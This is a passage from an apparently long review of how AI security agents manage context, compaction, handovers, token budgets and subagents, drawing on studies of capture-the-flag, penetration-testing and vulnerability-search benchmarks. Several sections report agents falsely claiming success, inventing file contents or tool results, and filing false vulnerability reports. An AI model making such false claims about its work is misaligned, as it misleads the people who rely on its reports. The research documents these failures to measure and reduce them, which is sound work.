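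In the earlier example, with 10,000 tokens of instructions and 4,000 more per call, a scaffold that truncates at 200,000 tokens drops the result of call 5 before request 53. If the scaffold instead compacts at 130,000 tokens, the threshold McFadyen and colleagues used, and each summary is 10,000 tokens long, it writes summaries before requests 32 and 60. The check is then still in the context at call 80 only if both summaries include it.

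An agent can reopen a source file whose contents have dropped out of its history, but an investigator may find that the logs have expired, and a penetration tester may be unable to repeat an attempt under the same conditions. The agent also has to realise that something is missing. This is easier when tool results are cleared than when the history is truncated, because the agent's own messages may still name the file it read at call 5.

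Scaffolds often combine methods of shortening the history. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, Claude Code tries steps that use less compute, such as compressing large tool outputs, before using a model to write a summary. OpenCode can delete old tool outputs as a separate step from summarizing.

### Truncation on cryptographic challenges

Truncation is the easiest method to study because it involves no summary whose quality could affect the result. In *The Impact of Context Window Constraints on ReAct Agents*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, Kose (2026) tested three models on 50 cryptographic capture-the-flag challenges with context limits of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The scaffold always kept the instructions and as many of the latest messages as would fit. Each model attempted each challenge once per limit, with at most 20 turns and 30 minutes.

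DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 36% of the challenges at 8,000 tokens and 44% at 32,000. GPT-5.1 solved 60% at 32,000, and neither model improved at 64,000. Gemini 3 Pro gained 16 percentage points between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens but only 4 more between 16,000 and 64,000, while the total cost of its runs rose from $14.37 to $21.47.

Kose recommends a limit of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens for autonomous security agents, which goes beyond the evidence. A run would have to add about 3,200 tokens per turn to fill 64,000 tokens in 20 turns. Many runs probably never reached the higher limits, so the choice between those limits made no difference to them. No agent in the study could have needed a fact from 75 calls earlier.

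The types of failure also changed with the limit. Kose counted hallucinations such as false claims of success, invented file contents and calls to nonexistent tools. Gemini produced them in 3.2% of turns at 8,000 tokens, 0.5% at 32,000 and 2.1% at 64,000. DeepSeek's rate fell steadily from 1.6% at 8,000 tokens as the limit rose. The high rates at 8,000 tokens are consistent with agents inventing what they can no longer see.

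The increase at 64,000 tokens is harder to explain. Kose attributes it to the agents spending more time on the hardest challenges, where noise may accumulate in the history. The difference between 0.5% and 2.1% is also small, no more than 16 turns, because each setting has at most 1,000 turns.

The number of commands that looked plausible but were wrong, such as ones that used an outdated variable, rose from 8 at the lowest limit to 23 at the highest. Runs with higher limits also lasted longer, so the agents may have issued more commands overall. Kose argues that truncation can help by removing failed attempts that the agent would otherwise imitate. That would fit Sinha and colleagues' finding that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. But Kose's agents repeated themselves at every limit, so the thesis gives this explanation little support.

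### Several remedies on the same tasks

Zeng and colleagues compared several methods on the office tasks in LOCA-bench, with 128,000 tokens of material to read. They tested clearing, compaction, a memory tool that lets the agent write and read its own files, and a display of the remaining space in the context window. They also let agents write code that calls the tools and returns only the final result.

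| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Clearing old tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Clearing old reasoning | 12.0% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Showing the remaining space | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| Memory tool | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Calling tools from code | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

One run out of 75 equals 1.3 points. Clearing old tool results therefore added one or two successes per model, while compaction added two for DeepSeek and Gemini and led to two fewer for GPT-5.2. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

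This was also a weak test of clearing and compaction, because the scaffold applied them to Gemini and GPT-5.2 only when the context reached 200,000 tokens, well above the average length of their unaided runs. In many runs, the scaffold probably never removed anything.

DeepSeek's results are more informative because its unaided runs averaged 191,000 tokens, which exceeded its 130,000-token window. When no other method was used, the scaffold dropped the oldest text, so for this model the table compares compaction with truncation. With compaction, the agent could work for much longer, averaging almost 1.5 million tokens per run, but it rarely finished the task correctly. The number of successes rose from 8 to 10.

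With the memory tool, Gemini had seven more successes and GPT-5.2 had four more, but DeepSeek had two fewer. Storing facts outside the context helps only if the model saves the right ones and looks them up at the right time. An agent that saved the exact check at call 5 would still have to remember to look it up at call 80.

Calling tools from code was the only method that clearly helped all three models, and it also shortened their runs. It keeps text from entering the context. In a code review, an agent could write a script that goes through every file and returns only the copy operations and the conditions around them. The agent would see only what the script returns, so a mistake in the script could hide the evidence.

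Claude Opus 4.5 also improved with this method, from 34.0% to 40.0%, and to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of it. With Anthropic's full agent scaffold, which includes compaction and helper agents, its score fell to 26.7%. In some runs it started helper agents without the tools they needed, used up much of its context, and eventually invented some of the missing details.

### How a summary can introduce a false claim

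Tirmazi and colleagues divide these methods into those that select old text and those that generate new text. Truncation and clearing select text, so whatever they keep is an exact copy. An exact copy can still mislead the agent, for example if the scaffold keeps a suspicion and drops the test that disproved it. A model that summarizes the history generates new text, so it can also add statements that were never there.

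In the length-check example, the summary might contain the sentence "The program validates the length of incoming data." This is a natural way to shorten the condition, and it might not matter in a different task. At call 80, however, it would look like proof that the copy is safe. The model could also copy a number wrongly, as one LOCA-bench agent did with a machine reading, or record a suspicion as if it were a tested result. Once the scaffold has removed the original text, nothing in the context contradicts the mistake.

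In Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, each new summary builds on the previous one, so later summaries can repeat an earlier one's errors. If each summary had a 90% chance of preserving a condition, the condition would survive two summaries 81% of the time and five 59% of the time. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

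A scaffold could avoid this by always summarising the original history, which many agents keep in storage. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, for an 800,000-token session with Claude Fable 5, writing a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 without caching and take about 26 minutes. The agent would have to repeat this for every new request.

Even a careful model can't know which details will matter later. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that lists the outside packages a program uses and compacts its history. Someone then asks whether any of those packages are on a list of vulnerable ones. To answer correctly for every possible list, the summary has to identify every package:

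- Minimum size in bits = N × log₂(U ÷ N), for N packages out of U possible ones

Identifying 400 packages out of 3 million takes about 5,150 bits, or less than a kilobyte. The list would easily fit in a summary, but the model would have to copy it in full. A phrase such as "about 400 packages, mostly for web development" would be accurate but wouldn't identify the packages.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service on questions of this kind. They put 15,000 items in the context and told the service it would only have to support questions about whether an item was among them. The answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size. The test is extreme, since few investigations depend on 15,000 separate facts, but it suggests long lists of packages, addresses or permitted systems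 are better kept in a file.

### Handing over to a fresh agent

A handover also relies on a model's account of the work, but the developer can specify what that account must contain. *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents* (Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues, at a 2026 workshop of the NDSS security conference) tested a system called CHAP, in which agents work in shifts. An agent can ask to be relieved when it reaches a natural stopping point, and the scaffold replaces it once its context exceeds 30,000 tokens. A separate agent then writes a report on the systems found, the access gained, the failed attempts and the areas not yet explored. The next agent starts with the original instructions and all the reports so far.

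CHAP keeps each report unchanged and tells the writer to add only new information, whereas a second summary in Codex would rewrite the first. A condition recorded at call 5 would therefore reach call 80 intact in CHAP, whether or not it was correct.

Vangeli and colleagues used 11 challenges based on real vulnerabilities and ran each twice with handovers and twice without. Each run used GPT-5.1 Codex mini and could take up to 220 steps, where a step is one command and its output.

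| | Without handovers | With handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per run | 27.3% | 36.4% |
| Challenges solved at least once in two runs | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Average cost per attempt | $1.02 | $0.69 |
| Average cost of a successful attempt | $0.27 | $0.37 |
| Average steps in a successful attempt | 82.2 | 101.6 |

The two versions differ by two successes in 22 attempts (eight against six), which is too small a difference to show that handovers make agents more capable. Over two runs, each version solved five challenges, and both solved four of the same ones.

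The evidence on cost is somewhat stronger. Attempts with handovers cost 32.4% less on average, mostly because failed attempts became cheaper. Successful attempts cost more and took about 20 more steps. Vangeli and colleagues attribute the extra steps to information lost in the handover, since the new agent first has to reorient itself.

The test also probably understates how useful handovers could be in longer runs. The model's window held 400,000 tokens, but Vangeli and colleagues set the threshold at 30,000 so that handovers would occur in every challenge. They acknowledge that this may have been too early. Each challenge also involved a single machine, so the agents never had to keep track of access across a network. Vangeli and colleagues did not compare their reports with ordinary summaries, so it is unclear whether the fixed outline made a difference.

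### Strong and weak agents need different amounts

How much history to keep may depend on the model. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to edit another agent's context before each step. Their system, AdaCoM, can rewrite, merge or delete any message, or leave the context unchanged. They trained a separate editor for each of four agents, rewarding it mainly when the agent answered a question correctly. They also trained editors that always wrote a summary. They tested the editors on 150 difficult web-search questions and ran each question three times.

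| Agent | Unedited history | Always summarised | AdaCoM | Average context after AdaCoM's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% | 1,900 tokens |
| Kimi-K2 | 18.6% | 33.8% | 36.2% | 3,400 tokens |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8% | 32.2% | 36.7% | 5,200 tokens |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 7,000 tokens |

Editors learned to keep more of the history for agents that did better with all of it. The editors for DeepSeek and Kimi shortened the context after nearly every step, while those for Qwen and GLM let original tool results accumulate and shortened them only occasionally. Constant summarising helped the two weaker agents most and made GLM perform worse than it did with no editing.

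With only four agents, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24. The pattern is plausible, though, because a strong model can use details that would only distract a weak one. It implies that a developer who upgrades to a stronger model should check whether the old compaction settings cut too much for the new model.

AdaCoM's editors often kept a short list of the task's requirements, open questions, rejected answers and searches that had found nothing. The list was especially useful for Kimi, which had repeated itself in 42.6% of its tool calls. A security agent could keep a similar list of failed attempts and the systems it has permission to test.

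When an untrained editor edited the history, the four agents' average score fell from 24.2% to 22.0%. Models in Mittal's tests also did worse with a shortened history. AdaCoM needs an extra model call at every step, and its changes to earlier text reduce the savings from caching.

Yi and colleagues tested only search and research tasks, and their editor could process at most about 33,000 tokens at a time. The 7,000-token figure is therefore not a recommendation for security work, where the exact wording of a condition matters more than in most web searches. Current models may also benefit from much longer histories.

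### When shortening costs more than it saves

Lu and Chen tested history compression on vulnerability searches, using the same ten tasks and four agents as in their token measurements. The method, AgentDiet, has a cheaper model remove redundant or outdated text from the agent's history. These are the total costs for all ten tasks, including the cheaper model's work:

| Agent | Cost unaided | Cost with AgentDiet | Successes unaided | Successes with AgentDiet |
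|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | $21.43 | $15.94 | 8 | 8 |
| Cybench | $49.34 | $28.10 | 5 | 4 |
| OpenCode | $8.58 | $11.26 | 10 | 10 |
| EnIGMA | $21.06 | $25.24 | 5 | 4 |

AgentDiet lowered the cost for two agents, including Codex, and raised it for the other two. But on the seven tasks that Codex solved both with and without AgentDiet, the method made it 10% more expensive, so Codex's overall saving came from the other three tasks.

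Compressing the history costs money. On Cybench, AgentDiet cut the main model's bill by 62%, but paying for the cheaper model that did the compression reduced the overall saving to 43%. Compression can also remove text that the agent still needs. In two of OpenCode's ten runs, Lu and Chen found clear evidence that the agent retrieved information again after AgentDiet had removed or summarised it. They counted only cases where they could see the text before and after compression and the later retrieval, so they may have missed others.

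The saving for Codex did not recur on a second set of 20 tasks, where AgentDiet raised Codex's total cost from $132.65 to $176.67 and OpenCode's from $4.38 to $10.12. Each agent also solved one fewer task.

Lu and Chen also tested three methods that leave the history unchanged: one that suggests likely flaws, one that reports which code a test has reached, and one that maps the connections between functions. They compared 160 runs that used one of the four methods with unaided runs of the same agent on the same task. Only 39 (24.4%) succeeded where the unaided run had also succeeded and cost less.

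That percentage makes the methods look somewhat worse than they were, because the unaided agent had failed in 48 of the comparisons, so the methods had no success to keep. In the other 112, the methods kept the success at lower cost 35% of the time. But even when both runs succeeded, the run with the added method was cheaper in only 39 of 91 cases. If the methods had no effect and costs varied randomly between runs, about half would have been cheaper. The methods also turned 21 successes into failures and 14 failures into successes.

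### Storing facts apart from guesses

Lu and Chen's own tool, AVRI, keeps a record of evidence outside the context. Slack's alert-investigation service uses a journal for a similar purpose. AVRI's record links each fact about the code to the lines that support it. It labels facts, the agent's guesses, and the results of running the program separately, because a condition that looks dangerous in the code may not cause a crash.

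To build the record, AVRI analyses the code in two directions. In the length-check example, it starts from the incoming message and finds that the second byte becomes the length n. It also starts from the copy operation and finds that the copy is unsafe when n is greater than 8. It then combines this with the conditions for reaching the copy:

- The first byte selects the mode that leads to the copy.
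- n is greater than 8.
- n is no greater than the amount of data received.

The last condition is the check from call 5. If the agent loses the original text, it can retrieve the exact condition at call 80, see that the check does not limit the copy to eight bytes, and construct a valid test. If AVRI can't establish a link, for example because it can't tell which function a call invokes, it marks that link as unresolved instead of guessing.

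Saved evidence can also become outdated. When the source code changes, AVRI invalidates the results that depended on it. When the agent withdraws a guess, AVRI marks everything that relied on it for review. In the earlier example of a false record, AVRI would have flagged the second note when the first was corrected.

AVRI stores the whole record outside the context rather than putting it back at every step. The agent can request a particular result, and the scaffold can make saved evidence available when it compacts the history.

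On the second set of 20 tasks, AVRI reduced Codex's total cost by 18.0%, from $132.65 to $108.75, and OpenCode's by 23.7%, from $4.38 to $3.34. Codex still solved 17 tasks and OpenCode still solved all 20. On the stricter test, which also checks the repaired program, Codex improved from 13 tasks to 15 and OpenCode stayed at 18. AVRI was the only method in the comparison that lowered the cost for both agents without reducing either one's number of successes.

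These results are promising but preliminary. They come from the tool's developers, who ran each task once, and costs can vary considerably between runs. AVRI was also given the point where outside input enters the program, which limits how much code it has to analyse. Its rules suit memory errors in C and C++ better than other flaws, such as mistakes in who may access a file.

AVRI also changes how agents read code by returning a function together with its callers and the relevant declarations. Some or all of the savings may come from this change rather than from the stored evidence. Running the same tasks without the stored evidence would show how much each contributes.

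## Whether a larger token budget helps

Agents solve more security tasks with a larger token budget, at least when an external check can confirm their success. The extra tokens do not make an agent's individual claims more trustworthy, and an agent can use most of them on an unproductive lead.

A security team can spend extra tokens on one longer run, on more independent runs, or on a larger context window that keeps more of the history. Most of the published evidence is about longer runs.

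### Longer runs on security tasks

In March 2026, AISI published results from tests it had run alongside Irregular, an AI security company. Each used a selection of its own private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

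Each further gain of the same size therefore takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the next 25 points would take a total of 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

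Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. AISI's later studies used 71 and 78 similar tasks, so 8% is probably about six tasks. AISI considers its samples large enough to establish the effect but too small to measure success rates precisely. The long attempts were fairly cheap, costing about $10 on average and always less than $60.

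Longer tasks need larger token budgets. In a later post, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions, and week-long tasks took billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing security tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. Raising the budget 20-fold, to 50 million tokens, gave it the same chance on tasks about six times as long, or about four hours. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

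Runs this long depend on compaction. In the earlier example, each step adds 4,000 tokens, and a 10,000-token summary replaces the history whenever the context passes 130,000 tokens. At that rate, a budget of 10 million tokens covers about 130 requests and 4 summaries, and 50 million covers about 640 requests and 22 summaries. If real runs are even roughly similar, some agents succeeded after a model had summarized their history many times. But AISI did not run the same tasks without compaction, and it cannot say how much of the gain comes from the scaffold rather than the model.

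### Why older models level off

According to AISI, older models soon stopped benefiting from extra tokens because they had trouble keeping track of their progress, recovering from failures and planning far ahead. The post includes no analysis of failed runs to support this explanation, but the explanation fits the loops and forgotten instructions that other researchers have observed.

The June 2026 paper by McFadyen and colleagues at AISI has more detailed evidence. It covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven. Six models were tested on the five benchmarks outside security, ten on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and five on The Last Ones. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models could solve more of the hard tasks, and they were more consistent on the tasks they could solve. As the token budget grows, an older model's success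 rate levels off once it has solved the tasks it can, because the remaining tokens go to tasks it failed at every budget tested.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

A curve can also flatten because a model has few steps left to complete. On The Last Ones, the curves for the oldest model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the newest (Mythos Preview) both levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

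All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, but the threshold for "improving" was low. A model only had to gain about 0.3 percentage points between 25 million and 50 million tokens. Each model made 355 attempts, five per task, so two more successes in that range were enough. The finding shows that performance had not quite levelled off at 50 million tokens, but it doesn't show that a team would gain much from a larger budget.

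### What the tests count as a success

Outside security, the gains varied widely. These are the average gains when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from the highest level that evaluators typically use:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
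| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two programming benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on them when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is the clearest case of extra tokens making no difference, because its budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

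All these scores reflect lenient rules on repeated answers. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and on most benchmarks the run counted as a success if any of them was correct. Wrong answers carried no penalty beyond the tokens they used. In half the runs, the scaffold also gave the agent feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it.

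When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so letting a run continue can make its final answer worse.

Without feedback, many agents also left most of their token budget unused. The scaffold stopped a run when a judge model found three answers in a row equivalent. This rule ended 92% of the runs without feedback on SWE-Bench Pro and 66% on TerminalBench. The rest used up their tokens.

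In the security tests, the agents always learned whether they had succeeded. That is realistic for some penetration tests, but much less so for firmware reviews and alert investigations. AISI's curves are good evidence that more tokens help agents find things they can confirm, but they don't include the number of false claims agents made along the way, so they can't show whether a longer run produces a more accurate report.

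### Several runs instead of one

A budget of 10 million tokens allows one run of that length or ten runs of a million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options on the five benchmarks outside security by calculating the chance that at least one run succeeded. At the full budget, ten short runs did better than one long run on all five. The difference was small on the programming tasks, at 72.0% against 65.7% on TerminalBench and 70.1% against 67.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, and larger on Humanity's Last Exam, at 60.6% against 41.7%.

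Splitting the token budget across several runs helps only if each run still has enough tokens to make progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better than one only when each had between 2.3 million and 3 million tokens. The benefit was smaller for newer models, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short runs than with one long run.

The comparison did not include the security tasks, but splitting the budget into shorter runs would clearly fail on The Last Ones. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use the same total as one run of 100 million, and no model has completed that network with 10 million. Several short runs make more sense when each part of the work is small, as in Heelan's search for a kernel flaw, where every run was a single call to the model.

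### Twenty runs and five false reports

A success in one run out of ten is useful only if someone can tell which run it was. Suppose a program contains one real flaw. Each run finds it with probability 0.05, and each run makes one false report with probability 0.25. For 20 independent runs:

- Chance of finding the flaw at least once = 1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64
- Average number of false reports = 20 × 0.25 = 5

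These rates are invented, but they are not far from Heelan's results on his smaller excerpt, where 100 runs produced 8 correct reports and 28 false ones. With more runs, the chance of discovery approaches its limit while false reports keep accumulating:

| Independent runs | Chance of finding the flaw | Average false reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 64% | 5 |
| 60 | 95% | 15 |
| 100 | 99% | 25 |

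Going from 60 runs to 100 raises the discovery rate by four percentage points and adds ten false reports. Someone has to investigate each false report, which takes hours to days by Stenberg's estimate for curl.

A good check on findings helps far more than additional runs do. If the check accepts 95% of real findings and rejects 90% of false ones, 20 runs still have a 62% chance of producing a real finding that passes, and an average of only 0.5 false findings get through.

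Keeping only findings that at least two runs report would take less work, but it would work badly in this example. The chance that two or more of the 20 runs find the real flaw is 26%. If the false reports all came from the same misreading of the code, the chance that at least two runs repeat that mistake would be 98%. Agreement between runs of the same model shows that the model tends to reach a conclusion, but the conclusion may still be false.

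As with repeated clean runs, the calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the model can recognise this kind of flaw.

### How agents waste a budget

In Lu and Chen's 200 vulnerability searches, the most expensive scaffold solved only half its tasks. To find out why such failures happen, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 unsuccessful runs, 40 from each of five penetration-testing agents, in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* Two researchers classified the runs separately and then resolved their disagreements.

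In 42% of the failures, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, used a tool wrongly, or misread its output. In the other 58%, the agent had shown that it could use its tools, but it forgot login details it had found earlier (18% of all failures), committed too soon to one line of attack (16%), kept gathering information without acting on it (12%), or completed separate stages without connecting them (12%).

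The main cause of failure changed with the length of the task. Problems with tools and knowledge caused 68% of failures on web challenges that usually take one to three steps. On a simulated network of five machines, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of failures came from agents that lost their way. A larger token budget does little for either kind of failure, because it does not supply a missing tool, and an agent pursuing a hopeless approach can use the extra tokens to continue with it.

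Deng and colleagues trace the second group to a single cause, which is that agents cannot judge how difficult a task is while they are working on it. Their own system, PentestGPT v2, therefore calculates a difficulty score between 0 and 1 for each lead:

- Difficulty = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of the steps remaining, scaled so that the longest open lead scores 1 and the shortest scores 0. E is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for a guess to 1.0 for something the agent has verified. C is the share of the context window already in use, and S is the success rate of earlier attempts on the same lead. The formula uses relative values because, in a pilot test, the model's estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, but it ranked the leads fairly well.

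When the score is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information before committing to a lead, and when it is below 0.3, the agent acts on the lead. Between those values, the model chooses which to do. If the score stays above 0.8 after at least three attempts, the agent drops the lead, but it can return to it if it later finds something relevant elsewhere.

Suppose the longest open lead rests on a guess (E = 0.3), the context is half full, and S has dropped to 0.2 after three failures. The score is 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.77, so the agent keeps gathering information. If the context fills to 70%, the score rises to 0.81 and the agent drops the lead, although nothing about the lead has changed. That may be sensible when the agent is running out of room, but the decision reflects the agent's state as much as the task.

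PentestGPT v2 also keeps a database of machines, login details and weaknesses outside the context, and gives the model only the entries relevant to its current lead. Deng and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on:

| Version | Web challenges solved | Single machines fully compromised | Machines compromised in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
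| With better tools | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| With difficulty scores and search | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 of 5 |
| With external memory | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 of 5 |

Better tools helped most on the short web challenges and made no difference on the network. This fits the analysis of the failed runs, although each gain on the network amounts to one machine. The difficulty scores were added at the same time as a new search method, so the table does not isolate the effect of the scores. With Claude Opus 4.5, the full system solved 91% of the web challenges in its best of three rounds. The best of the four competing systems solved 61%, but part of that gap comes from the different tools those systems used.

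On the single machines, the new version of PentestGPT changed course sooner than the original, taking an average of 5.1 steps along a path before trying another, compared with 12.4. In one case, the original made 47 failed attempts with one approach and never tried the one that worked.

Giving up early can also cause failure. The new version failed on one machine because it dropped the right lead after three unsuccessful attempts. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot distinguish a hopeless task from an unfamiliar one that needs a new idea. An agent that gave up early might have missed AISI's successes that came after more than 10 million tokens. The network test also ended with one machine left because the agent ran short of tokens, so even an agent that manages its budget well may need a larger budget.

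### What a larger window buys

A larger context window can hold more evidence in its original wording, but the agent gets fewer steps from the same token budget. In the example with 4,000 tokens per step, 50 million tokens covered about 640 requests with compaction at 130,000 tokens. If the scaffold kept the full history in a million-token window, the same budget would cover only 156 requests, and the last one would contain 630,000 tokens. Summaries could no longer mislead the agent, but it would have only a quarter as many chances to try something. Caching would reduce the difference in dollar cost.

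None of AISI's tests varied the context window, so they do not show which option is better. Deng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They tested how well models follow a penetration-testing instruction as their context fills up, using 50 tasks and padding the context with realistic tool output. Accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. Once the window was more than 40% full, invented tool results made up 31% of the failures.

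PentestGPT v2 starts compressing its context at 40% of the window for this reason. The test used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are several generations old and have windows ranging from 128,000 to a million tokens. Forty percent is therefore about 51,000 tokens in the smallest window and 400,000 in the largest. If accuracy depends on the number of tokens rather than the share of the window, a 40% threshold will let the context grow too long in a large window. A team that pays for a larger window should measure where its model's accuracy starts to fall before letting the agent fill the window.

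### Attack and defence at the same price

*Beyond Success Rate* compared how much additional spending helps on offensive and defensive work. The attack tasks were the 39 challenges of Cybench, a benchmark that shares its name with one of the agents in Lu and Chen's study. For defence, agents answered 31 questions about two simulated incidents by searching records in Splunk, a log-analysis program. Each model made three attempts at every task, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. The researchers then calculated what each model would have scored if its attempts had stopped at $0.80:

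| Model | Attack tasks solved, $0.80 → full budget | Defensive points earned, $0.80 → full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

Claude and DeepSeek gained far more from a larger token budget on attack than on defence. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence, mostly because it had already solved nearly all the attack tasks for less than $0.80. A model's gain depends on how much it has left to solve as well as on the type of work.

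The additional successes were also more expensive. The AISI post recommends a measure proposed by Irregular, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For DeepSeek on the attack tasks, this works out at about $0.34 with the lower limit and $0.48 with the higher one. The 12 successes that the higher limit added cost about $1.54 each. (The costs per solve in *Beyond Success Rate* are three times as high because they divide the cost of all three rounds by the average number of successes in one.)

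On the defensive questions, the strongest models came close to their best scores within about 20 tool calls per question. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and averaged 6.5 calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 48 and scored about 21 points lower. On attack tasks, most models' scores levelled off within about 50 calls, but DeepSeek was still solving new tasks after 800.

The 20-call figure probably doesn't apply to a whole investigation. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agents received the answers to earlier questions, so each of those was one stage of a partly solved case. By contrast, Slack's complex cases take hundreds of model calls.

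Some models may also have remembered the answers, because the data has been public since 2017. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. Memory can't fully explain the results, though, because Claude Fable 5 earned only 14.6% without tools but 88.4% with them, averaging just over three calls per question.

In a separate test, *Beyond Success Rate* doubled DeepSeek's spending limit on the defensive questions from $2.10 to $4.20, and its score rose by only 0.9 points. This is weaker evidence against a larger budget than it seems, because the agents' total spending fell from $43.50 to $39.29. A limit on the number of messages also stopped 14 of the 93 attempts, which may have held the score down.

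The scores also varied for reasons unrelated to the budget. After OpenAI verified their account, the researchers repeated the defensive test with three GPT-5.6 models, and all three scored 12 to 14 points lower. The researchers do not know whether the verification, the date or something else caused the drop, which was larger than any effect of the budget on the defensive questions.

The proposed explanation for the smaller gains on defence is still plausible. A larger budget typically allows more attempts at an attack task and a chance to recover from a false start, but on a defensive question it often leads to more searches after the agent has already missed the important field in the logs. The Slack agent that looked for a parent process under the wrong field name would have learned nothing from more searches of that field.

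## Whether a team of expert agents helps

Dividing an investigation among several agents could make it more reliable in two ways. Each agent has less text to read, and a critic (an agent that checks other agents' findings against the evidence they cite) can catch mistakes before they reach the report. Either benefit is possible without the other, since agents can split up a program without checking each other's findings, and a critic can review a single agent's report without reducing how much that agent has to read.

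### Fifty calls divided among five agents

In the earlier example, with s = 10,000 tokens of instructions and d = 4,000 more per call, a single agent's context reaches 206,000 tokens by request 50, and its total input reaches 5.4 million. If five agents make ten calls each instead, each agent's context reaches only 46,000 tokens. Each agent processes 280,000 input tokens in total, so the team processes 1.4 million.

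For k agents that share n calls equally, the formulas become:

- Peak context = s + (n/k − 1)d
- Total input = ns + dn(n/k − 1)/2

The instructions take up 500,000 tokens in both cases, but the scaffold resends each result only to the agent that obtained it, which reduces the tokens used for results from 4.9 million to 0.9 million.

These figures leave out coordination and repeated reading. Agents that work on the same program often need some of the same files, and each has to read them separately. If every agent starts with 20,000 tokens of shared material, such as a map of the program, the scaffold resends it with all 50 requests, which adds a million tokens.

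| Arrangement | Peak context (tokens) | Total input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, full history | 206,000 | 5.4 million |
| One agent, compaction at 130,000 tokens | about 130,000 | about 3.4 million |
| Five agents, nothing shared | 46,000 | 1.4 million |
| Five agents, 20,000 shared tokens each | 66,000 | 2.4 million |

With 80,000 shared tokens per agent, the team would process as much input as the single agent with its full history. The team would also lose its advantage if each of its agents needed 22 calls instead of ten.

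The example also assumes that the work can be divided. Five agents can search five directories at once, but they can't follow one input through 50 functions in parallel, because an agent has to read each function to know where to look next.

### Why a lower peak can cost more tokens

Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, describe subagents as lowering peak context but using more tokens in total. A subagent is a helper that a main agent starts with a fresh context for one part of a task. The main agent sees only the subagent's final answer. In the other version of the experiment, the main agent loaded the same written instructions (called skills) into its own context and did the work itself.

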